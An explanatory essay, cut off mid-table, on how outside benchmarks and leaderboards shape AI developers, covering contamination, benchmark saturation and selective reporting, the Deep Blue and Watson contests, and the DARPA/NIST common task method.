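# Third-party benchmarks and leaderboards and their influence on AI developers

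## How an outside test can influence an AI developer

AI developers compete partly on test scores, and outside groups write many of the tests. A university group or a non-profit publishes a set of problems, developers run their systems on it, and the scores appear in product announcements and news stories. Some developers change what they build, release or report in response to their scores.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which people use to compare AI systems. MMLU, for instance, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores or by votes. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, members of the public compare two systems' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site uses those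 votes to rank the systems.

A third party is a body that runs or owns a test and does not itself develop the systems it tests. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models is a third party when it runs HELM, its suite of tests for language models, but OpenAI is not one when it scores its own model on a benchmark it wrote. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted in 2025 and found 36 that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. A third party can still take money from the developers it evaluates or sell them services, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a possible conflict of interest.

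### Ratings

Votes and games produce wins and losses, so there is no percentage of correct answers to report. The organiser estimates a rating instead, which is a number that predicts how often one competitor beats another. If one competitor's rating is d points higher than another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The expected score is the share of contests that the higher-rated competitor should win, with a draw counting as half a win. With a 10-point lead, the first-place competitor's expected score against second place is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.025)), or about 0.514, which is close to a coin toss. A 100-point gap gives about 0.64, and a 400-point gap gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

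Elo ratings, which come from chess, and Bradley–Terry ratings, which come from statistics, share this form. In the Bradley–Terry model, each competitor has a strength p, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as 10^(rating/400) gives the formula above. Elo adjusts a pair of ratings after each game, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once.

### How a test stops measuring what it did

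The traditional safeguard for a benchmark is a held-out test set, meaning questions and answers that the organiser keeps from developers so that they cannot train systems on them. For example, an organiser might publish 1,000 practice questions and keep another 500 on a private server. Machine learning practitioners have mostly ignored this safeguard. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that they put test sets on the internet even though statistical theory called for keeping them locked away.

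That makes contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, likely. For example, a developer might train a model on a copy of the web that includes a page of MMLU answers. Developers can check for contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one such check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It searched for identical stretches of text, then near-duplicates, then tasks with the same meaning in different words.

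A check of that kind won't catch training on the test task, also called benchmaxxing, in which a developer prepares a model for a benchmark's type of question without using the test questions themselves. For example, a developer might drill a model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams before running MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not regard the practice as cheating, but it distorts comparisons because some developers do more of it than others.

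Both problems are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a developer chooses training data to raise its MMLU score, the score may go up without the product becoming more useful.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), current methods read the handwritten digits of MNIST, once an important test for the field, with about 99.87% accuracy, which leaves little room for improvement.

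*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found saturation in 29. It measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models on a benchmark divided by the statistical error expected in that gap. The index is near 1 when noise could account for the whole gap and near 0 when it could not.

The exact share of benchmarks rated as saturated depends heavily on how the index counts questions. It treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, with the top model at 92% and the fifth at 90%. If it is counted as 100 questions, the error is about 4 points and the index is 0.78, which is "high" saturation on the index's scale. If all 10,000 are counted, the error is 0.4 points and the index is practically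 zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used full question counts across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band. So the finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is more reliable than the figure of "nearly half". They also found that private test sets gave little protection, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

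### How a score reaches the developer

A score on a website matters to a developer only because other people act on it. Dave and colleagues map six kinds of actor involved: developers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and media. They drew the map to frame a simulation of private tests, but it is also useful outside the simulation.

Some buyers look at leaderboards directly and weigh them by how much they trust published scores over their own experience. Others only hear about scores in the news. Scores influence both groups because buyers can't easily inspect what an AI system can do. The press decides which scores most people hear about, and it doesn't always check them. Baack and colleagues cite research by Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who found that AI coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value.

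Investors also use benchmark scores. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its "moat", or protection against competitors. Its first piece of evidence was that Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Dave and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which capital flows to high scorers, making high scores more valuable and giving every developer more reason to pursue them.

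The map does not include job candidates. Engineers choosing between two laboratories can read a leaderboard as easily as customers can, and some probably do, but this is a guess based on how the other channels work.

The effect on research priorities is older and better established. Benchmarks began partly as a tool for deciding what to fund, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* traces how they became the main way to coordinate research around shared problems. A new method usually has to beat the best score on a relevant benchmark before other researchers will take it seriously. Benchmark writers therefore have some influence over what researchers work on, including researchers at companies.

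Regulators see public leaderboards, technical reports and audits, but they cannot directly observe a developer's true capabilities. Unlike the other actors, they can impose a compliance rule, which is a requirement, fixed in advance, that a developer either meets or is penalised for breaking. One such rule, in the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols.

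Finally, outside tests can influence a developer's decisions about what to work on and when to release it. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to improve ChatGPT even if that delayed advertising and a personal assistant. He wrote that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Tangermann expected OpenAI to release a new model within days, probably in response to Google's Gemini 3, which had beaten OpenAI's best models on benchmarks.

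The memo shows a chief executive giving his staff a public ranking as a goal, but that isn't enough to conclude that a leaderboard caused the code red. Google was also a commercial threat, and when OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, discussed the alert on stage that month, he talked about faster improvement in "focus areas within the models" (Fortune, 2025).

### Four ways to respond

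A developer that cares about its score on a test can improve the system generally, prepare specifically for the test, select or withhold results, or stop taking part in it. Developers combine these responses, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which one produced a given score.

Everyone hopes an outside test will lead to general improvement, which shows when a system that does better on the test also does better on tasks nobody was aiming at. For years researchers tuned image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and the models' ranking there largely matched their ranking on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. They ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but their accuracy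 figures did not carry over, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems stresses. Those models also all had the same training data, which is no longer true of language models.

Preparation for the test can account for a lot of apparent progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 language models and asked whether those trained after November 2023 did better than older ones given the same computing power. They fitted this equation:

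A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older models that used the same computing power in their main training run, and about 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. When all the models were first given the same practice, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, the newer models' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

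Newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to come from practice with its multiple-choice format rather than from contamination, meaning that the models had memorised its answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models showed no special advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. Knowing MMLU's answers would not have helped with ARC. The researchers could also produce a similar gap by giving practice to older models, and remove it by giving all the models more practice.

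This is strong evidence about the models studied, which had at most 70 billion parameters and published figures for the amount of training text. It is weaker evidence about the largest closed models, which an outsider cannot put through the same procedure. Giving models equal practice also costs the evaluator money and requires suitable practice data. A follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), proposes equal practice as a solution when benchmarks meant to test similar skills rank the same models in contradictory orders.

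Developers can also prepare for a leaderboard by training models for the kind of judgement it collects. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on their preferences. People liked the result, but early versions that relied heavily on this method barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that ziyunli excerpts in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. This shows that a model can please the people who compare its answers without getting much better at science. The comparisons were OpenAI's own and not Arena votes, so the episode doesn't show OpenAI gaming Arena.

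The third response, selecting or withholding results, requires no change to the system. A developer runs many tests and publishes the results it likes. Baack and colleagues collected data from 139 model releases and found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in a single release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. A reader who wants to compare two companies' models from their announcements will often find no common test.

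We can't tell from those figures how many bad scores developers left out. Some benchmarks were new, some suited only one kind of product, and the study covered only announcements, not the longer technical documents that may contain other results. But developers do not seem to have chosen benchmarks for their quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the benchmark came after that report.

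A developer leaves a test when it stops taking part or stops reporting scores for its new systems. OpenAI has done this with SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, although PitchBook could still cite independent evaluations on it, because a third party with access to a model can run a public benchmark without the developer's permission. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) also lists no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test. Saturation is the obvious explanation, since several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, but cost or marketing strategy could also explain the missing scores. Their absence makes comparison harder for smaller competitors. India's models have their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, but there are no current scores from the leading models to compare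 them with.

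## Deep Blue and Watson: public contests against human champions

Before AI developers competed on leaderboards, the best-known tests of AI were games against people. IBM twice built a machine to beat human champions in public. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Watson won a match on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Each contest gave IBM's engineers a definite target and the company publicity. The work's usefulness beyond the contests is harder to judge.

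### The Fredkin Prize

Chess already had most of the organisation that a test needs, including a notation for recording games, tournaments with agreed rules and, by the 1960s, Elo ratings. A programmer could enter a program in a tournament and get a rating to improve on. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that these institutions did as much as the game itself to make chess central to AI research. (Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists adopted as a standard laboratory animal.) Researchers working on language or deductive reasoning had no comparable way to show steady progress.

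In 1980 Edward Fredkin, a computer science professor, created a prize for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion. Carnegie Mellon University awarded it. Two smaller awards were for earlier milestones, and the Chess Programming Wiki lists the recipients of all three.

| Award | Machine | Recipients | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Belle | Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories | First machine to reach master level |
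| $10,000 | Deep Thought | Five Carnegie Mellon graduate students | First machine to reach international master level |
| $100,000 | Deep Blue | The IBM team | First machine to beat a world champion |

Carnegie Mellon gave the second award to its own students. There was little room for favouritism, because the students' machine had to earn its standing in games against human players rather than on a test the university marked.

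The Fredkin Prize seems to have influenced at least one important developer. Feng-hsiung Hsu began designing chess chips as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and then set out to win the prize, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*. He eventually shared the $100,000 with Murray Campbell and A. Joseph Hoane Jr., according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. The money can't have mattered much to IBM, which spent millions of dollars on Deep Blue.

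### Building a machine to win

Most chess programs of the period looked ahead using the minimax algorithm. The program lists its possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and stops at some depth. It scores each final position with an evaluation function. A simple one adds up the pieces, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

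Suppose the program has two moves. After the first, the opponent's two possible replies lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to the program. After the second, the replies lead to +1 and 0. The first move could lead to the best outcome, but a sensible opponent would choose the reply worth −5, so the program plays the second.

Looking ahead is difficult because the number of positions grows so quickly. With an average of 38 legal moves per position, looking four half-moves ahead means scoring about 2 million positions, and looking six ahead means about 3 billion. Alpha–beta pruning skips branches that can't affect the final choice. At best, it cuts the effective number of continuations at each half-move from 38 to about 6, the square root of 38.

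In 1950, Claude Shannon, the mathematician who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, described two approaches. A program could examine every line to a fixed depth, or use knowledge of chess to pick a few promising lines, as strong human players do. Shannon preferred the selective approach. Programmers mostly chose the exhaustive one because it was easy to write, hard to break and improved with faster computers. They almost completely abandoned selective search after the program Chess 4.0 used exhaustive search to win the American computer championship in 1973.

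Thompson and Condon then designed custom hardware for Belle to do some of the chess calculations. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle were made about a thousand times faster. If pruning leaves 6 continuations at each half-move, such a machine could search nearly four half-moves deeper. David Levy and Monty Newborn, who both wrote books on computer chess, estimated that each extra half-move adds 50 to 70 rating points, so the faster machine would gain roughly 190 to 270 points. A 230-point lead, the middle of that range, gives an expected score of about 0.79.

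Hsu's group at Carnegie Mellon built ChipTest and then Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. IBM hired Hsu, Campbell and their colleague Thomas Anantharaman in 1989 to build a computer that would beat Kasparov, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. Kasparov beat Deep Thought in both games of a match that year. Scientific American attributes the hiring to IBM's admiration for the group's technology. EBSCO adds that the company knew how valuable the publicity would be if Hsu succeeded, and both motives probably played a part.

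By 1996 the machine, now called Deep Blue, could examine 100 million positions a second. It played Kasparov in Philadelphia that February and won the first game. No computer had previously beaten a reigning champion under normal time limits. Kasparov won the match 4–2.

IBM's engineers then doubled Deep Blue's speed for a rematch, and the new version had 480 custom chess chips. The company also hired grandmasters. Joel Benjamin helped tune the program's rules, and three others supplied a library of opening moves. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, also mentions methods to disguise the computer's strategy. Unlike better endgame databases, which would help against any opponent, disguise is useful only against one who is trying to work out how the computer plays. Critics later joked that IBM had built a machine for playing chess against Garry Kasparov.

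### The 1997 match and its disputed conditions

IBM staged the rematch in New York in May 1997, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. The Fredkin Prize came from outside the company, but IBM both hosted the match that decided it and owned one of the competitors. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. They drew the next three, and Kasparov resigned the sixth after just 19 moves, losing the match 3½–2½.

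The dispute over fairness began before the match. Kasparov asked to study other games Deep Blue had played, as a grandmaster would before facing any serious opponent, but IBM refused. He prepared with ordinary PC chess programs instead, while IBM's team could study all the published games of his career.

After losing, Kasparov suggested that human players had helped the machine during the second game. IBM denied it and said its staff had changed the program only between games, which the rules allowed. Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's logs. IBM refused at the time but later put the logs on the internet. The accusation has never been proved. IBM could have avoided much of the trouble by giving the logs to a neutral referee from the start.

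On the 44th move of the first game, a bug sent Deep Blue into a loop, and it got out by playing a random legal move. Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence. He played worse in the next game, although he denies that the move had unsettled him. If it did, the match partly measured his nerves.

Kasparov demanded another match, but IBM refused and dismantled the machine. Hsu had the right to use the design independently of IBM, but he also turned Kasparov down. IBM stopped taking part while it was ahead, and nobody could check the result by repeating the match.

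A rematch would have been useful because six games are too few to measure playing strength well. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6, or 0.58, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. But the results varied so much from game to game that the standard error on that score is about 0.15. The match is consistent with anything from Deep Blue being about 160 points weaker than Kasparov to its being about 350 points stronger. It proved that a computer could beat the world champion in a match, as the Fredkin Prize required, but did not establish that Deep Blue was the better player. Ensmenger notes that Deep Blue had played too few games even to qualify for an Elo rating.

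### Rating lists and the case of Rybka

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) was meanwhile measuring chess programs in a much less dramatic way, by playing them against each other at tournament time limits on standard hardware. It played thousands of games and published the moves, along with each program's rating and error bars. With 1,000 games and results as varied as those of the 1997 match, the uncertainty in a rating falls to less than 20 points either way. In 2000, the association also calibrated the ratings using games against people, since games between programs can't show how the programs would do against humans.

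The top program's rating on the list rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 3573 at the end of 2020, an average of 54 points a year. Some of that gain came from faster computers, because the "standard hardware" changed over time. But the association sometimes kept the same type of machine for years, so ratings from those periods show what programmers achieved without new hardware. On a computer with an Athlon 1200 processor, the leading program had 2709 points at the end of 2001 and the leader at the end of 2007 had 2935, a gain of 226 points that must have come from better software.

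Deep Blue's 480 custom chips would have ruled it out of the SSDF's comparison, and it is hard to imagine a company wanting to enter. The SSDF's ratings could show a programmer whether this year's version was better than last year's, but they could not win anyone front-page newspaper coverage. The SSDF stopped publishing the list at the end of 2023.

The SSDF list ranked programs by how well they played, regardless of who had written the code. Rybka, by the programmer Vasik Rajlich, topped the list at the end of every year from 2006 to 2012 and won four consecutive World Computer Chess Championships, from 2007 to 2010. In June 2011 the International Computer Games Association, which ran the championship, took away those titles and banned Rajlich for life. Its investigators had compared Rybka's code with that of two other programs, Crafty and Fruit, and concluded that he had copied from them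 without acknowledgement, breaking a rule that entries must be original work. Rajlich denied it. Rybka stayed at the top of the SSDF list for another year and a half.

### *Jeopardy!* as an engineering target

*Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports how IBM's next contest began, as told by David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project. In his account, a company vice president was in a restaurant in 2004 when the other diners suddenly rushed to a television to watch Ken Jennings, who was in the middle of winning 74 games of *Jeopardy!* in a row. The vice president wondered whether a computer could play, and the idea went around the company's divisions for a couple of years before it reached Ferrucci.

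Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain in *Building Watson* that IBM took up *Jeopardy!* because it wanted a challenge that would attract as much interest as Deep Blue but have clearer relevance to its business. IBM's customers had huge collections of documents and needed precise answers from them. In a slide presentation, Ferrucci (2010) listed "The Next Deep Blue" as one of the goals.

On *Jeopardy!*, a host reads out a clue and three contestants race to press a buzzer. The first to buzz wins the clue's dollar value for a right answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one. Clues cover almost any subject and often involve puns or riddles. The show's producers owned the game and its writers wrote the clues for human contestants, so IBM did not set its own questions. However, IBM negotiated an agreement with the show to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that needed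 spoken instructions from the host.

Because wrong answers cost money, the machine had to know when to keep quiet. If it is right with probability p on a clue worth v dollars, buzzing earns it on average

pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v

which is positive only when p is above one half. (This ignores what opponents might do with the clue, which can change the decision late in a game.) A machine that knows a lot but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones will lose money.

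Ferrucci's team therefore measured both the share of clues the system answered and its precision, meaning the share of those answers that were right. A system with good confidence estimates can raise its precision by answering fewer clues. For example, a system that has the right answer to 40 of 100 clues has a precision of 40% if it answers them all. With perfect confidence estimates, it could answer only the 50 clues with the highest confidence, still get 40 right, and raise its precision to 80%. With useless estimates, its precision would stay at about 40% however few clues it answered.

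The team then analysed nearly 2,000 past games and plotted the same two numbers for each game's winner. They called the resulting cluster of points the "Winners Cloud" and made it their target.

| Player or system | Share of clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier system, PIQUANT, answering everything | 100% | 13% |
| PIQUANT, answering only its most confident clues | 5% | 47% |
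| Watson at the end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson in 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical past winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings during his winning streak | 62% | 92% |

Testing on old clues guided Watson's engineers much better than the prospect of a televised match. A match gives one result at the end, whereas the team could try a new idea on thousands of old clues and see within days whether it improved Watson's performance. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years and also measured Watson's progress on clues it had kept out of training.

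A human winner's 45% is the share of clues on which that person knew the answer and beat two rivals to the buzzer, while Watson's 70% is the share it would have chosen to answer with nobody else playing. The team acknowledged this difference, but anyone who saw only the chart could easily conclude that Watson already knew far more than the champions.

### How Watson answered and how it played

Watson's question-answering software, DeepQA, first analysed a clue to determine what type of answer it required. The rules did not allow Watson to use the internet, so DeepQA searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, newspaper articles and other texts and generated several hundred possible answers. A quick filter cut these to about 100. More than 50 scoring programs then examined the evidence for each remaining answer.

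Take the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." One of the retrieved passages reported that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scoring program that counted matching words would give Ford and Nixon nearly equal marks. Another that analysed the grammar would favour Nixon, because he received the pardon. DeepQA combined the scores using weights learned from about 25,000 old clues, and Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, give the formula that turned the total E into a confidence:

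confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, and a total of 2 gives about 88%.

The variety of the show's clues discouraged the team from taking shortcuts. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different types of answer, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues. Special rules for presidents and capital cities would not have been enough, so the engineers had to build methods that worked on ordinary text about almost anything, which was what IBM wanted to sell.

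Those methods did carry over to another test. In 2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon adapted DeepQA to questions from TREC, a shared evaluation of search and question-answering systems. DeepQA answered about 35% correctly before the adaptation and more than 60% after a few weeks of work, while two older systems designed for TREC scored below 50%. The transfer required adaptation, but the result is good evidence that aiming at *Jeopardy!* had improved question answering in general.

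Other parts of Watson were useful only on the show. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes how IBM built a simulator of the game and used millions of simulated matches to train Watson's betting. Certain hidden clues, called Daily Doubles, let a player bet up to everything they have won so far. Watson used the positions of these clues in past episodes to estimate where they were likely to be, then looked for them there. Near the end of a game, it could run simulations to decide whether buzzing would raise its chance of winning. None of this helped Watson find correct answers, as Murdock and Tesauro say, but it made Watson much harder to beat.

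Watson also played more than 100 practice games against former contestants before the televised match, the last 55 of them against very strong champions. It won 64% of the earlier games, but the team judged that it was still not ready for the best players.

### The match and the buzzer

Watson's opponents were Jennings and Brad Rutter, probably the two best players in the show's history. Ferrucci (2013) recalls sitting in the audience with company executives and major clients on January 14, 2011, at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. The show broadcast the match a month later. Watson finished the two games with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, and won the $1 million first prize.

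Many viewers remember Watson's wrong answer of "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities" better than the score. Watson had only 14% confidence and would normally have stayed silent, but every player has to answer the final clue of a game. The engineers had deliberately not forced answers to fit the category. They had once tried a rule that made Watson choose from a list of the twelve months whenever a clue asked for a month, and it then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar because "Ramadan" was not on the list.

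The more serious complaint was about the buzzer. Contestants may not buzz until the host has finished reading the clue and a light comes on, and anyone who presses too early is locked out for half a second. Watson received the clue as electronic text and an electronic signal when the buzzers became active. It then used a mechanical device to press a real button in about a hundredth of a second. Jennings said afterwards that Watson's consistent timing gave it a big advantage over human reflexes. IBM replied that good players time their press to the host's voice instead of waiting for the light, that Watson could not do this, and that it buzzed only when its confidence in an answer was high enough.

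Both points are fair, but a simple calculation suggests that the buzzer mattered a great deal. Suppose each of three players wants to answer 70% of the clues, independently of the others. If they are equally quick, each gets to answer about 32%. If one of them always buzzes first, that player's share more than doubles to 70% without any extra knowledge, and the other two split what is left. Real games are messier, and Watson wasn't always first, but when all three players know most of the answers, the result depends heavily on buzzer speed.

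Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that so few games could not give statistically meaningful results about question answering. Their tests on thousands of stored clues are better evidence of what Watson could do than its televised victory. Similarly, the SSDF's long lists are better evidence about chess programs than Deep Blue's six games in New York.

### What chess did for AI research

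Ensmenger mainly argues that the choice of chess drew AI research away from the study of human thought. Early researchers had hoped that a chess program would teach them how people think. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, wrote in 1958 that the program should make good moves for the right reasons. But tournaments rewarded only good moves, and the easiest way to get better moves was to search deeper on faster hardware. Researchers therefore built machines that played superbly but revealed little about human thought, since people rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns.

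He adds that the Fredkin Prize made this narrow focus worse, and he blames competition and cash prizes for IBM's failure to reveal Deep Blue's workings to the satisfaction of other researchers. John McCarthy, who helped found both AI and computer chess, made a similar complaint in 1997. He compared computer chess to a genetics in which scientists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing, which would produce some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

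The prize is only partly to blame for the focus on exhaustive search, because programmers had largely settled on that method by the mid-1970s, several years before Fredkin offered any money. Tournaments, ratings and the method's convenience had already pushed them toward it. The prize probably kept talented people such as Hsu working on it for longer. We also can't observe what AI researchers would have discovered if they had chosen another problem. Computers of the 1970s were extremely slow by later standards, so more ambitious work on language or learning might have stalled anyway.

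Defenders of the chess programs say that fast calculation turned out to be useful in its own right. An article excerpted in ArtsJournal's *How Teaching Machines To Play Chess Cracked The Code To Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers made progress once they stopped trying to copy the brain and used the speed of computers instead, and it cites medical diagnosis and self-driving cars as examples. IBM's history claims more for Deep Blue itself, saying its design influenced financial modelling, data mining and drug development. But IBM paid for the machine, and its claims are mostly about running many processors at once, which it would have had reasons to work on without chess.

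Go provides a better test of Ensmenger's view that the choice of game influences which methods researchers develop. When Ensmenger wrote, the best Go programs played like good amateurs because Go has too many possible moves for exhaustive search, and some researchers hoped the game would push AI in a more fruitful direction. To a large extent it did, which supports his view. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat top players in 2016 and 2017 using neural networks trained to suggest promising moves and evaluate positions. But search remained useful, because AlphaGo also used these networks to guide a search through a tree of moves. The combined system was closer to the selective approach Shannon had preferred in 1950.

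### What became of Watson in medicine

IBM had named healthcare among the uses for Watson from the beginning. In February 2013, after the match, it announced Watson's first commercial application, helping to decide on the use of lung cancer treatments at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, together with the insurer WellPoint. Encyclopedia.pub records a claim from that year by Manoj Saxena, the head of IBM's Watson business, that 90% of nurses who used Watson followed its guidance. That figure doesn't show whether the guidance was right.

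The larger projects went badly. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a system to advise cancer doctors and shelved it in 2016, before it was in routine use with patients. A University of Texas audit found the project had cost more than $62 million. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology. Its developers had trained it on a small number of invented patient cases. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, its healthcare division, to an investment firm, Francisco Partners.

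Some of the difficulty was foreseeable from the way the *Jeopardy!* test worked. Watson had learned from about 25,000 clues, each with an answer that everyone accepted. No such collection exists for cancer treatment, where specialists disagree, the right choice depends on the patient and the outcome may not be clear for years. Murdock and Tesauro pointed out in 2012 that a practical system would need different measures of success. On the show a correct second choice earns nothing, but a doctor might find a list of five possibilities very useful if the evidence for each was convincing. They expected that a system's ability to convince people would be hard to measure and essential to its success.

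The failures don't prove the technology behind the quiz-show win was worthless. Hospital projects can fail because of poor management, awkward record systems or overselling, and IBM used the Watson name for many products that differed from the machine on television. DeepQA had also done well on TREC's questions, which were much closer to *Jeopardy!* clues than a patient's medical history is. A hospital deciding whether to buy Watson in 2013 would have learned more from a trial on its own past cases than from the show.

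## Speech recognition, TREC and ImageNet: shared tests with hidden answers

TREC, which IBM used to check whether DeepQA could answer more than *Jeopardy!* clues, is one of a series of tests that the US government began in the 1980s. Many research groups took the same test without seeing the answers, then explained their methods to each other. The format started in speech recognition and spread to search engines, image recognition and most of machine learning.

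### The common task method

Researchers call this format the common task method. It works like this:

1. A sponsor picks a task, such as transcribing telephone calls, and a metric, such as the share of words a system gets wrong.
2. The sponsor publishes training data, in this case recordings with correct transcripts, and every team builds its system from them.
3. A neutral body keeps a held-out test set. It sends the teams new recordings but keeps the transcripts.
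4. Each team runs its system on the new recordings and sends in the output.
5. The neutral body scores all the output in the same way and publishes the results. The teams then meet to explain their methods.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored the speech programmes. NIST, the federal standards institute, served as the neutral body. It has supplied speech researchers with test protocols and reference test sets since 1987, according to its article *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*.

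American funders wanted independent evaluation because earlier language research had disappointed them. In the 1960s the government asked John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, to review its spending on machine translation. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, Pierce thought the field was prone to "glamor and deceit" and that its researchers admired grand theories of language instead of checking whether the translations were any good. His review nearly ended American funding of machine translation for decades. Pierce also criticised speech recognition, and DARPA stopped funding it in the mid-1970s for about ten years.

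Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted funding for speech recognition in the mid-1980s by building his programme around evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. The first tests were small. In early 1987 the contractor BBN tested its system on 100 sentences, 25 from each of four speakers.

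According to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the method began as insurance against fraud and became a very effective way to share techniques. A team with a poor score could hear which techniques the best team had used, try them on the same data and see whether they helped. Small university groups could also take part without paying to record and transcribe hundreds of hours of speech.

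*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) follows the statistician David Donoho in calling benchmarks the key driver of progress in machine learning, because they make comparison and competition easy. This is hard to prove, because tasks with clear right answers are easier to turn into shared tests but probably also easier for machines to learn. Machine learning might have done best on those tasks even without shared tests.

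### Switchboard: two decades of telephone calls

The best-known speech benchmark uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on assigned topics. Its metric is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words inserted + words deleted + words substituted) / words in the correct transcript

If the caller says "please call me back on Monday" and the system writes "please call back on Sunday", it has deleted one word and substituted another. The error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

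*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews twenty years of results, and later papers from Microsoft and IBM continue the series.

| Year | Group | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
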